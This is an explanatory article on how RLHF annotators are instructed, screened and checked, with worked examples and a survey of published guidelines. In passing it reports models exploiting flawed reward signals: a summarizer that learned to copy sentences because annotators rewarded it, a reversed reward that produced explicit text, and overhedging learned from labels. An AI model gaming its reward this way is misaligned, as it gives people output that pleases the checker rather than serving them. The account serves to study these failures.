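# Guidelines and training for the people who compare language-model responses

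## What do annotators do, and what does a guideline decide for them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A language model first learns to predict which words are likely to follow a given text, and at that stage it reproduces the patterns in its training text, including abusive and misleading ones. To turn the model into an assistant, developers pay people to read two responses to the same request and mark the better one. They then adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones people chose. These people are called annotators, labelers, raters or crowdworkers. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Annotators work from written instructions, called the guideline, which can be anywhere from a single sentence to many pages long.

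Developers ask for comparisons because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as part of the reason such data works so well. A person who could not draft a decent contract clause may still see which of two drafts is clearer.

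### One comparison, from prompt to assistant

Suppose a user asks how the US presidential election works. In one response, the assistant apologizes that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other response offers several fluent paragraphs on the Electoral College, presented as the result of a search, but it gives the number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote this pair by hand as a test item, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reprints it. The researchers judged the apology better, but an annotator who does not know the figures could easily choose the other response.

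In ordinary data collection, the model writes the responses. Bai and colleagues had annotators chat with a model about anything they liked. At each turn, the annotator saw two replies, picked one, and continued from there. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained by RLHF. The researchers took most of their prompts from customers and had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so roughly 33,000 training prompts gave them several hundred thousand labeled pairs.

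A comparison label records only which of two responses an annotator preferred, so both may be wrong or both excellent. If several annotators judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their verdicts, for instance by keeping the majority choice or recording the share of annotators who chose each response.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model.) Developers train it until responses that annotators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. In the last step, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person reads these responses during training. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 customer prompts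 without human labels, so the reward model had to apply what it had learned from annotators to cases they had not seen. Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, but the labels still come from the same kind of comparison.

### How choices become scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. Then

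P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) - r(A)))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability that an annotator chooses A is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The formula also implies that r(A) - r(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses A.

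Suppose a developer rewords one sentence of the guideline and leaves both responses unchanged. Under the old wording, annotators chose A 60% of the time, so the odds were 1.5 to 1 and the fitted gap was ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Under the new wording, they choose A 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is more than three times as large.

How much such a gap affects the assistant's behavior depends on how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes this penalty, with a weight that Ouyang and colleagues write as β. In the ideal solution of the trade-off between reward and drift, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, then with β at 1 the trained model would write A in 60% or 80% of cases, just as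 the annotators chose it. With β at 0.5 the figures are 69% and 94%, and with a much smaller β both approach 100%. Real training stops short of the ideal and real reward models make errors, but the arithmetic explains how a preference held by a modest majority of annotators can turn into something the assistant does nearly every time.

The formula simplifies how people choose, though it can fit their choices quite well. Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two responses' scores predicted how often annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one. The predictions were very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness labels, and slightly under-confident for those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The good fit held for responses like those in the training data, but no longer held when the team optimized the assistant towards much higher scores.

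A label also doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer. Someone who picks the long answer about the Electoral College may like its detail, confident tone or length, or may believe it is true, and the label is the same in each case. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model combines into one number, along with the annotator's culture and the labeling interface. On the election pair, Anthropic's reward models scored the inaccurate answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because a person had written the item, while the reward models had been trained only on responses by language models. That is plausible, but if annotators favor answers that look well informed, a reward model still has little data from which to learn the difference between looking informed and being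 right.

### What a guideline can settle

An annotator cannot tell which of the two election answers should win just by reading them, because the choice depends on several earlier decisions. If the developer does not make those decisions in the guideline, each annotator makes them alone.

A guideline first sets the criterion for choosing between responses, because the same click can mean opposite things under different criteria. Bai and colleagues ran two tasks on nearly the same screen. In one, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

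A guideline with more than one criterion needs to rank them for cases where they conflict. An annotator who puts helpfulness first has at least some reason to choose the detailed election answer, since most of it is usable, but one who puts truthfulness first has to choose the apology. The ranking can change even within a project. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

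How a developer handles ties changes the data. The developer can let annotators declare two responses equal, force them to choose, or collect close calls and then discard them. Bai and colleagues had annotators rate the strength of each preference, discarded every comparison with the weakest rating, and counted the rest equally regardless of strength. Discarding close calls removes a good deal of guesswork, but it also leaves the reward model with few examples of responses that people found equally good.

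Worked examples show annotators how to apply a term when its definition isn't enough. "Truthful" is easy to define but hard to apply to an answer that is mostly right. One sample pair in the guideline that ranked an honest apology above a confident error, and briefly explained why, would settle the election case and many like it.

A guideline also decides whether annotators should check facts, and with what tools. Bai and colleagues told theirs that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much checking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, were stricter and required a search engine for any comparison that depended on facts. For the election pair, this decision probably matters more than any other, because an annotator who doesn't look up the number of electors may never suspect an error that a search would reveal in seconds.

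Finally, a guideline can specify whose point of view the annotator should take. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what annotators' judgments are for, compares some questions an annotator might be asked: which response best fits company policy, whether most people would find a response offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. The same annotator could honestly answer these three questions differently about the same text.

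Companies that buy labels from a data vendor agree with the vendor on long instructions full of corner cases and priorities. According to Lambert, these documents normally stay inside the lab, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether a finished assistant's behavior matches the guidelines its annotators were given.

Even a thorough guideline leaves gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment. Some of those judgments may not reflect settled opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioral research showing that people sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, make up preferences on the spot from cues in the question, or understand the same question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped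 for 18.6% of prompts. Clearer wording can help annotators who read a question differently, but it may not help those who have no opinion to report.

### Agreement, and when to want it

The simplest check on a set of labels is to give the same comparisons to two annotators. Their agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which they choose the same response. The number flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

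kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If each annotator picks the left-hand and right-hand responses equally often, chance agreement is 50%. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50), or 0.46, which is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

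The same agreement rate can mean much less when one answer is far more common than the other. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) report that one group of annotators sorting posts into hateful and not hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.20. These figures imply chance agreement of about 67%, which a split of roughly four to one between the two labels would produce. When annotators compare two responses in random order, their answers stay close to balanced, so the agreement rate is less misleading.

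The choice probability in the Bradley-Terry example also determines how often annotators agree. If each annotator independently chooses A with probability 0.6, two of them will agree 52% of the time (0.36 for both choosing A plus 0.16 for both choosing B). At 0.8, they will agree 68% of the time. A change of wording that widens the reward gap will therefore raise agreement, whether or not the new wording is better. Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as both accepting the wrong number of electors.

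Whether a developer should want high agreement depends on the purpose of the labels. Röttger and colleagues supplied the standard terms, prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply one view, which the guideline sets out. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, which may differ. Low agreement in prescriptive annotation is a warning that annotators misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was unclear. In descriptive annotation, it may reflect real differences in view, but it can also result from carelessness, and the agreement figure alone cannot show which.

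By 2025 and 2026 many annotators were themselves language models, and developers were combining human and model labels in several ways. The obvious motive is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels are consistent but share the same slant, and he describes work that sends hard comparisons to people and the rest to models. Liu and colleagues had people verify a small set of labels under a strict protocol, showed those labels to language models as examples to imitate, and used the results to train a reward model that helped filter a much larger pool, ending with 26 million pairs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a panel of models scored responses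 against rubrics, which are guidelines broken into named criteria with their own scales. Two people then judged a sample of the pairs by the same rubrics, agreeing with each other at kappas between 0.71 and 0.86. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses human comments directly in the scoring. Either a model judge reads what annotators wrote about two earlier responses to a prompt before it compares new ones, or a reward model learns from all such comments in advance. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and model labels those companies used for their latest assistants, though Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

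## What does a detailed guideline tell an annotator to do?

The annotation guideline that outsiders know best is the one OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues reprint about a page of it in an appendix, and Lambert cites it as the popular public example of the instructions that come with purchased preference data.

An annotator working from this guideline reads a request that a customer sent to OpenAI, along with several model outputs. The request may be a direct instruction, such as to write a story about a wise frog, or it may be indirect. For example, a customer might type a few movie reviews, label each as positive or negative, and end with an unlabeled one. The annotator then has to infer that the customer wants a label for the last review. The annotator scores each output from 1 to 7 for overall quality, answers some yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranks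 all the outputs, with ties allowed.

### Three words and their examples

OpenAI wanted outputs to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It defined each word in one sentence and then listed examples, which contain most of the practical guidance.

A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. The examples under this definition would settle more disagreements than the definition itself. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It doesn't assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. It asks for clarification when a request is too confusing, and it doesn't ramble. It also doesn't invent circumstances. If someone asks for a polite reply to an email without saying whether they are free next weekend, the reply shouldn't claim that they are. The model can make things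 up when the request clearly calls for it, as when someone asks for an email to Socrates.

A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A truthful summary, for example, adds no details that the original lacks. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should say that she didn't. Replying that the reasons are unclear would leave the user believing that she had been in jail, even though the reply asserts almost nothing.

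The definition of harmless covers physical, psychological and social harm to people, damage to property and the environment, and harm to institutions that human wellbeing depends on. The examples are much narrower: treating people with respect, not threatening or abusing them, not writing sexual or violent content unless the user wants it, and not giving bad practical advice or promoting crime. None involves the environment or institutions, so annotators had to work out for themselves what such harm would look like in a model's answer.

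### When the more helpful response is also the less accurate one

For most tasks, annotators were to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. OpenAI made an exception when three conditions held together:

- one output is much more helpful than the other
- that output is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

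Suppose a user asks what to do about the yellowing leaves on their potted basil. Response A lists four likely causes, with a way to check for each and a remedy. It also incorrectly states that basil originally comes from Italy (it is native to tropical Asia and Africa). Response B tells the user to check the water and the light, and contains no errors.

B is more truthful, so the general ranking favors it, and the annotator has to check whether the exception applies. A is much more helpful because the user could act on it straight away. Its error is slight, since nobody would treat the plant differently because of it. Houseplants are not a high-stakes domain. All the conditions for the exception are met, so the annotator prefers A.

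Now suppose the user has a fever and asks what to do. Response A explains which common medicines reduce a fever, who should avoid them, and which symptoms call for a doctor. It also says that paracetamol first went on sale in the 1980s, which is decades too late. Response B recommends rest, fluids and talking to a pharmacist, and contains no errors. A is again much more helpful and its error is again slight, but the exception doesn't apply to medical advice, so the annotator should choose B.

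That verdict is a little odd, because a wrong date in the history of a drug can't hurt anyone. The high-stakes condition depends on the subject of the request, not on where in the answer the error lies. OpenAI may have wanted it that way, since an annotator without medical training can't reliably tell a slight medical error from a serious one. Annotators also had some room to depart from the rule, because the ranking held only "for most tasks" and the instructions ended by telling them to use their best judgment. One annotator could therefore reasonably choose A by common sense, and another could reasonably choose B by following the rule literally.

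OpenAI added a rule for outputs that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. The annotator decides which one is more likely to harm the end user and ranks it lower. If one answer gets the origin of basil wrong and another recommends enough fertilizer to burn the roots, the annotator ranks the fertilizer answer lower. If the task doesn't make clear which flaw is worse, the annotator marks a tie. Annotators could also mark ties in the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues dropped those pairs before training the reward model.

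For borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This test is useful because most people can recognize good service. It works less well for fiction, because a customer assistant's tact does little for a reader who wants to be frightened. Requests for newly written text, including stories, made up 45.6% of the customers' prompts.

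### Helpfulness first during training

These priorities applied only to the final evaluation; annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. They would therefore choose the detailed answer for both the fever question and the basil question. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to score the detailed fever answer higher, and the evaluators would mark the assistant down for giving it.

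Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They put off training for them because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not settled how. Applications carry different levels of risk, so customers would probably need to be able to adjust what the model refused. A model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. InstructGPT usually followed users' instructions even when that could lead to harm, which the researchers call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, at the same size. The change of priorities is a likely reason, but the team trained no second model with truthfulness and harmlessness first, so it is unknown how much of this behavior came from the guideline.

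### Why the team stopped asking about potential harm

Earlier in the project, annotators had also marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out models, and annotators could not see what a customer was building. A stream of insults is harmful from a public chatbot but useful for training a filter to detect insults.

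OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones. Annotators marked whether an output:

- was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- contained sexual content
- contained violent content
- encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
- denigrated a protected class
- gave harmful advice
- expressed an opinion
- expressed a moral judgment.

Annotators can answer most of these questions from the text alone, whereas they could only guess at the one the team replaced. The question about harmful advice still requires some guessing about consequences. The question about customer assistants has annotators imagine a context, since the real one is missing. InstructGPT's outputs were more often appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's, but everything else on the list came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference.

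### Other guidelines in public view

OpenAI published part of a later guideline after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the company could not foresee every request, so it outlined a few categories for its annotators (it calls them reviewers) instead of writing detailed instructions for every input. The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to more general ones, such as not taking a position on controversial topics.

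The published part covers political and controversial subjects and is dated July 2022. In *‘I can’t answer that’*, the Fortune editor Kopytoff (2023) reported that ChatGPT was to decline requests for content that promotes hatred of a protected group or glorifies violence. On "culture war" topics such as abortion, it was to describe people's viewpoints without judging one group as good or bad. It could write an argument for using more fossil fuels. It was not to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made. These passages describe an acceptable answer to each kind of request, but the InstructGPT instructions are more useful to an annotator who must choose between two flawed answers.

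*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of freely downloadable models, describes a different approach to conflicts between criteria. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, judging either helpfulness or safety, each of which had its own guideline. No annotator had to weigh the two qualities against each other, so instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful under one guideline and unsafe under the other. Annotators also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Anthropic had counted all but the weakest preferences equally, but Meta used their strength in training, pushing the scores of the two responses further apart when annotators saw a clear difference.

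The conflict arose again when Meta assembled the safety data. Annotators recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer response. This put safety first as firmly as a written rule would have, without requiring annotators to apply one. It also removed any cases in which they sincerely thought the unsafe response was better.

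Meta was more direct with the people who wrote example responses for the model to imitate. It told them to put harmlessness above helpfulness if a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, and it listed four kinds of content to avoid: criminal activity, dangerous behavior, abuse and sexually explicit material. The year before, OpenAI had told the annotators who worked on InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above harmlessness.

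The chip company NVIDIA has released the largest recent sets of human preference data, according to Lambert, and its guidelines grew over several projects. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated single responses on five qualities, using written criteria for every rating level and some annotated examples. NVIDIA later had annotators compare pairs of responses and told them to concentrate on substance. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted the annotators' written reasons for their choices. About 90% mentioned qualities close to the ones NVIDIA had defined, while 5.9% mentioned style. NVIDIA takes this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but annotators who have just read that substance matters will naturally write about substance, even if a confident tone swayed them.

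*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built on those instructions to collect about 40,000 comparisons. Annotators rated each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and justified the rating in 10 to 50 words. The scale had no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid, and one such mark was enough to remove the pair. For code, annotators also judged whether the program had enough comments and followed established coding styles. For languages other than English, they were to penalize a response in the wrong language. They could search the web but could not use language models, which would have made the labels partly artificial.

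OpenAI now publishes a much broader document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI said it intended researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF to use the document as a guideline, and that it would also explore how far models could learn from the text directly. The first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), drew partly on documentation that OpenAI had already used for RLHF. It separates rules, which no customer or user can override, from defaults, which they can. One default covers whether a request for code should get an explanation or only the code. An annotator comparing two responses can count a broken rule against a response whatever the user wanted, but a departure from a default may be right if the user asked for it. When it is unclear how the document applies, *Our approach to the Model Spec* recommends going back to the aims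 in the preamble, a fallback similar to the customer-assistant test but more abstract.

A recent academic guideline treats accuracy more strictly than OpenAI did in 2022. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven scholars produced training data in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. The scholars labeled model responses great, acceptable or unacceptable, and wrote or edited better responses where a model had failed. These better responses had to be factually accurate, and helpfulness could not make up for an error. The principles deliberately left some questions open. Where recognized scholars disagree, a good response had to report the disagreement and distinguish majority from minority views.

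### What remains secret

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. All the developers named some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as their aims, but they rarely specified what should happen when these conflict. He also found little about how developers choose and train annotators, and found recent documents less open than older ones. The public documentation therefore mostly lacks the kind of rule used to choose between answers in the basil and fever examples.

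Even the published guidelines are incomplete. OpenAI released only a portion of its 2022 reviewer guidelines. In both the February and October editions of its *Model Spec* (2025), the company notes that the public version "may not include every detail", though it describes that version as fully consistent with the behavior it intends. Much guidance also never reaches a formal document. The InstructGPT researchers answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI later held weekly meetings with its reviewers. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no openly released model has come with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

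### What detail is good for, and what it costs

The simplest argument for a detailed guideline is consistency. If the fever case has a written answer, annotators in Manila and Ohio can both give it, and so can someone who joins the project six months later. OpenAI's annotators seem to have found their instructions clear. All 19 who answered a voluntary survey agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. The annotators still agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so people can understand the same instructions and apply them differently.

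A developer who writes a detailed guideline also has to make trade-offs openly. If a written rule is wrong, people can find the mistake and argue about it, as with the high-stakes condition and the date in the history of a drug. If the guideline is published, outsiders can do this too. When OpenAI released its instructions on political topics, it pointed out that it had told reviewers not to favor any political group, and it described any remaining biases as "bugs, not features". Critics could check that the text contained this instruction, but not whether reviewers had followed it.

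The first drawback of a detailed guideline is its length. An annotator has to keep the definitions, examples and exceptions in mind through a long series of comparisons, and will have questions. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 people partly so that they could communicate closely with them. Wang and colleagues had more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, recruited and managed by two outside companies, so much depended on how each company explained the task. Annotators at Scale AI, who handled the general, scientific and coding comparisons, tended to call one response clearly better. Those at Translated, who handled the multilingual comparisons, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed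 less in quality. If training is the reason, annotators at the two companies used the same words on the scale to mean different things.

No guideline covers every case, so developers keep revising theirs. OpenAI changed the InstructGPT instructions throughout the project, sometimes because they were confusing or inconsistent, and it updated the July 2022 reviewer guidelines that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Revised instructions can still contain mistakes. In another set of instructions from the InstructGPT project, annotators rated how plausibly an output continued a given text from 1 (not plausible at all) to 7. The same instructions later give a plausible continuation a score of 2, which looks like a leftover from an older scale of 0 to 2.

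Revising the guidelines also mixes labels made under different versions of the rules. In the earlier example, rewording a sentence raised the share of annotators choosing response A from 60% to 80%. If half the labels come from each period, A wins 70% of the comparisons in the training data, and the reward model learns a score gap of about 0.85, which lies between the gaps that the two wordings imply. The developer gets a preference that neither version called for, unless someone recorded which version each annotator used and discards or relabels the older data.

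A clear instruction can also have too strong an effect. OpenAI told its annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators therefore favored answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned the same preference. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and would depend on factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density.

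## How are annotators selected, trained and checked against researchers?

Annotators learn some trade-offs only through practice. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with the more important ones nearer the top, but gave no fixed rule for weighing them against each other. The researchers told annotators that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website".

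Developers often screen candidates by having them judge sample responses, and hire those who do well. New annotators then practice on pairs with gold labels, which the researchers set and treat as correct. They get feedback on their choices and have a place to ask questions. The researchers keep checking the annotators' work for drift, a gradual change in how they judge. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes how developers use agreement between annotators to check consistency, and agreement with experts to help decide whom to keep. OpenAI found in 2019 that annotators can agree well with one another but poorly with experts.

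### Annotators who liked copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four texts. Annotators picked the most positive and happy continuation of a book passage in one task, and the best summary of a Reddit post in another. The researchers supplied brief instructions and up to about 100 example comparisons, and left quality control to the labeling company Scale AI.

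Scale first taught the task to a few annotators it trusted. It collected questions on which several of them agreed, mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. These questions tested whether freelancers agreed with the trusted annotators. Scale only sometimes compared the freelancers' answers with the researchers'.

The researchers checked the data afterwards by labeling 100 of the questions themselves. On the summaries, a researcher and an annotator chose the same one 38% of the time, when random choice among four would give 25%. Two annotators agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%. On the happy continuations, a researcher and an annotator agreed 44% of the time, two annotators 38% and two researchers 62%. (The main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between researchers and annotators, but the appendix, which has the full table,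 assigns those numbers to pairs of annotators.)

The model trained on the annotators' choices copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators mainly checked for copying, since a copied sentence is almost certain to be accurate and takes seconds to verify. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told annotators to penalize invented information but did not mention copying. If the trusted annotators had the same habit, other annotators who did would have scored well on Scale's test questions.

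The problem was worse because the researchers kept retraining the reward model as labels came in. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have gone into training. Annotators also had no quick way to report a problem. One night a programming error reversed the reward. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested giving annotators something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

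### Practice, feedback and repeated checks

For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to inspect the labels, and worked much more closely with the annotators. They first did many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few annotators and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group.

New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on. The researchers paid by the hour, so annotators earned nothing extra by rushing.

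Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the original post. This exposed ambiguous phrases that a reader who already knows the story can easily miss. Most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10-20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. Annotators could raise difficult cases in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

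To check whether annotators' standards drifted, the researchers included comparisons between an early model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. A change in how often annotators chose the early model's summaries would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check would miss a shift that affected only other kinds of summaries, such as those from the later, better models.

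On summaries from one of the early models, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error are wide enough that the difference may be due to chance, but it could also be real, because each researcher sometimes departs from the researchers' majority view. If researchers judge independently, a person who always chose the majority's favorite would agree with any one of them up to about 84% of the time. Annotators trained on the researchers' explanations may have learned something close to that majority view.

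The 77% agreement rate covers only part of the data. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the best annotators on the easiest, and the researchers estimate 73% for the whole training set. Some pairs are hard for anyone to judge. One pair summarizes what a woman without a mother in her life wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary states that she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four of the seven trained annotators preferred the inaccurate summary.

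The most common choice among three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator on the same pairs. If every pair were equally hard and annotators made mistakes independently, the three annotators' most common choice would have matched about 81% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some pairs are harder than others or that annotators tend to make the same mistakes, which voting cannot correct. The team still usually collected one label per pair because it preferred labeling more pairs to getting more reliable labels.

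When Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the reward model. The worst annotators were already gone, so the result is of little help in deciding whether to screen at all. It does suggest that, once a team is reasonably good, discarding its weaker members' labels can remove as much useful information as noise.

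### The InstructGPT screening test

InstructGPT's annotators faced a much wider range of requests than people comparing summaries, and some of the material was sexual, violent or political. Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who would recognize such content and respond to it well. They recruited candidates through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, and tested them on four things:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
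- **Ranking responses.** Candidates ranked several model responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
- **Writing answers to sensitive prompts.** The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how well it handled a request that needed care.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

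The soft cutoffs for selecting annotators were 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. A question about cultural groups helped them assemble a team with broad knowledge, because they could not legally hire by demographic group.

A 75% cutoff for comparisons is demanding if the test pairs resemble ordinary work. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a typical researcher would have narrowly failed. The tasks differed, and the test may have used clearer cases, but a strict cutoff on hard pairs would reject many careful people.

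Candidates to annotate for HREF, a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, had to get at least 9 of 10 easy pairs right. Someone who guessed would pass about 1% of the time, so the test is a good way to exclude people who aren't reading. But it can't show how those who pass will handle a close call between a helpful answer and an accurate one.

### Did the screening work?

The annotators who passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same two sources, without a screening test, to check whether other people would like the model too. The second group produced no training data, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

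The screened group scored 4.7 points lower than the unscreened group, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, given reported margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points. But the two groups may not have judged the same pairs, since the researchers don't say that they did. The unscreened group only did evaluations, in which the responses often came from models of very different quality. If the screened group's 72.6% comes from the training data, many of its pairs came from a single model or from similar ones and would have been harder to tell apart. On the summarization project, the type of pair alone changed agreement between researchers from about 65% to about 80%.

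The screening may also have lowered agreement. The researchers wanted people who noticed offensive content and who, as a team, knew about many different groups. Such people could well disagree more often than randomly chosen freelancers, because one may recognize a slur that another doesn't know.

The two percentages also don't show which group's judgments were closer to the researchers', although half of the screening test measured agreement with researchers. They do show that annotators can agree with each other at a high rate without a screening test, so a developer cannot cite 72.6% as proof that screening works.

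### Why Anthropic did without gold labels

Anthropic selected its annotators in 2022 by reading what they wrote. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a record of good work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to chat with their models. About 20 of the most active workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers looked only at this group's conversations, judging how sophisticated and varied they were. They kept a list of the best workers and hired others through Upwork after a similarly light check. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses well. The researchers stayed in daily contact with these annotators over Slack, a workplace chat service, where they discussed hard cases.

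The usual checks did not suit open-ended conversation. Gold labels work best when everyone can label the same items, but here each annotator chose the topic and wrote the messages, so the response pairs differed from person to person. The researchers also updated the models often, which changed the responses.

Researchers tried having annotators review each other's conversations and rate the choices made in them, but the ratings were a poor measure of quality. Sophisticated conversations tend to produce two good responses that are hard to tell apart, so reviewers disagreed more often with the original annotator's choice. Annotators who took on difficult subjects often got lower scores than those who kept to easy ones. Firing annotators for low scores would have removed some of the most useful ones.

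Bai and colleagues then considered grading people on how well they reviewed others' conversations instead of grading the conversations they wrote. These grades did not match the researchers' spot-checks either.

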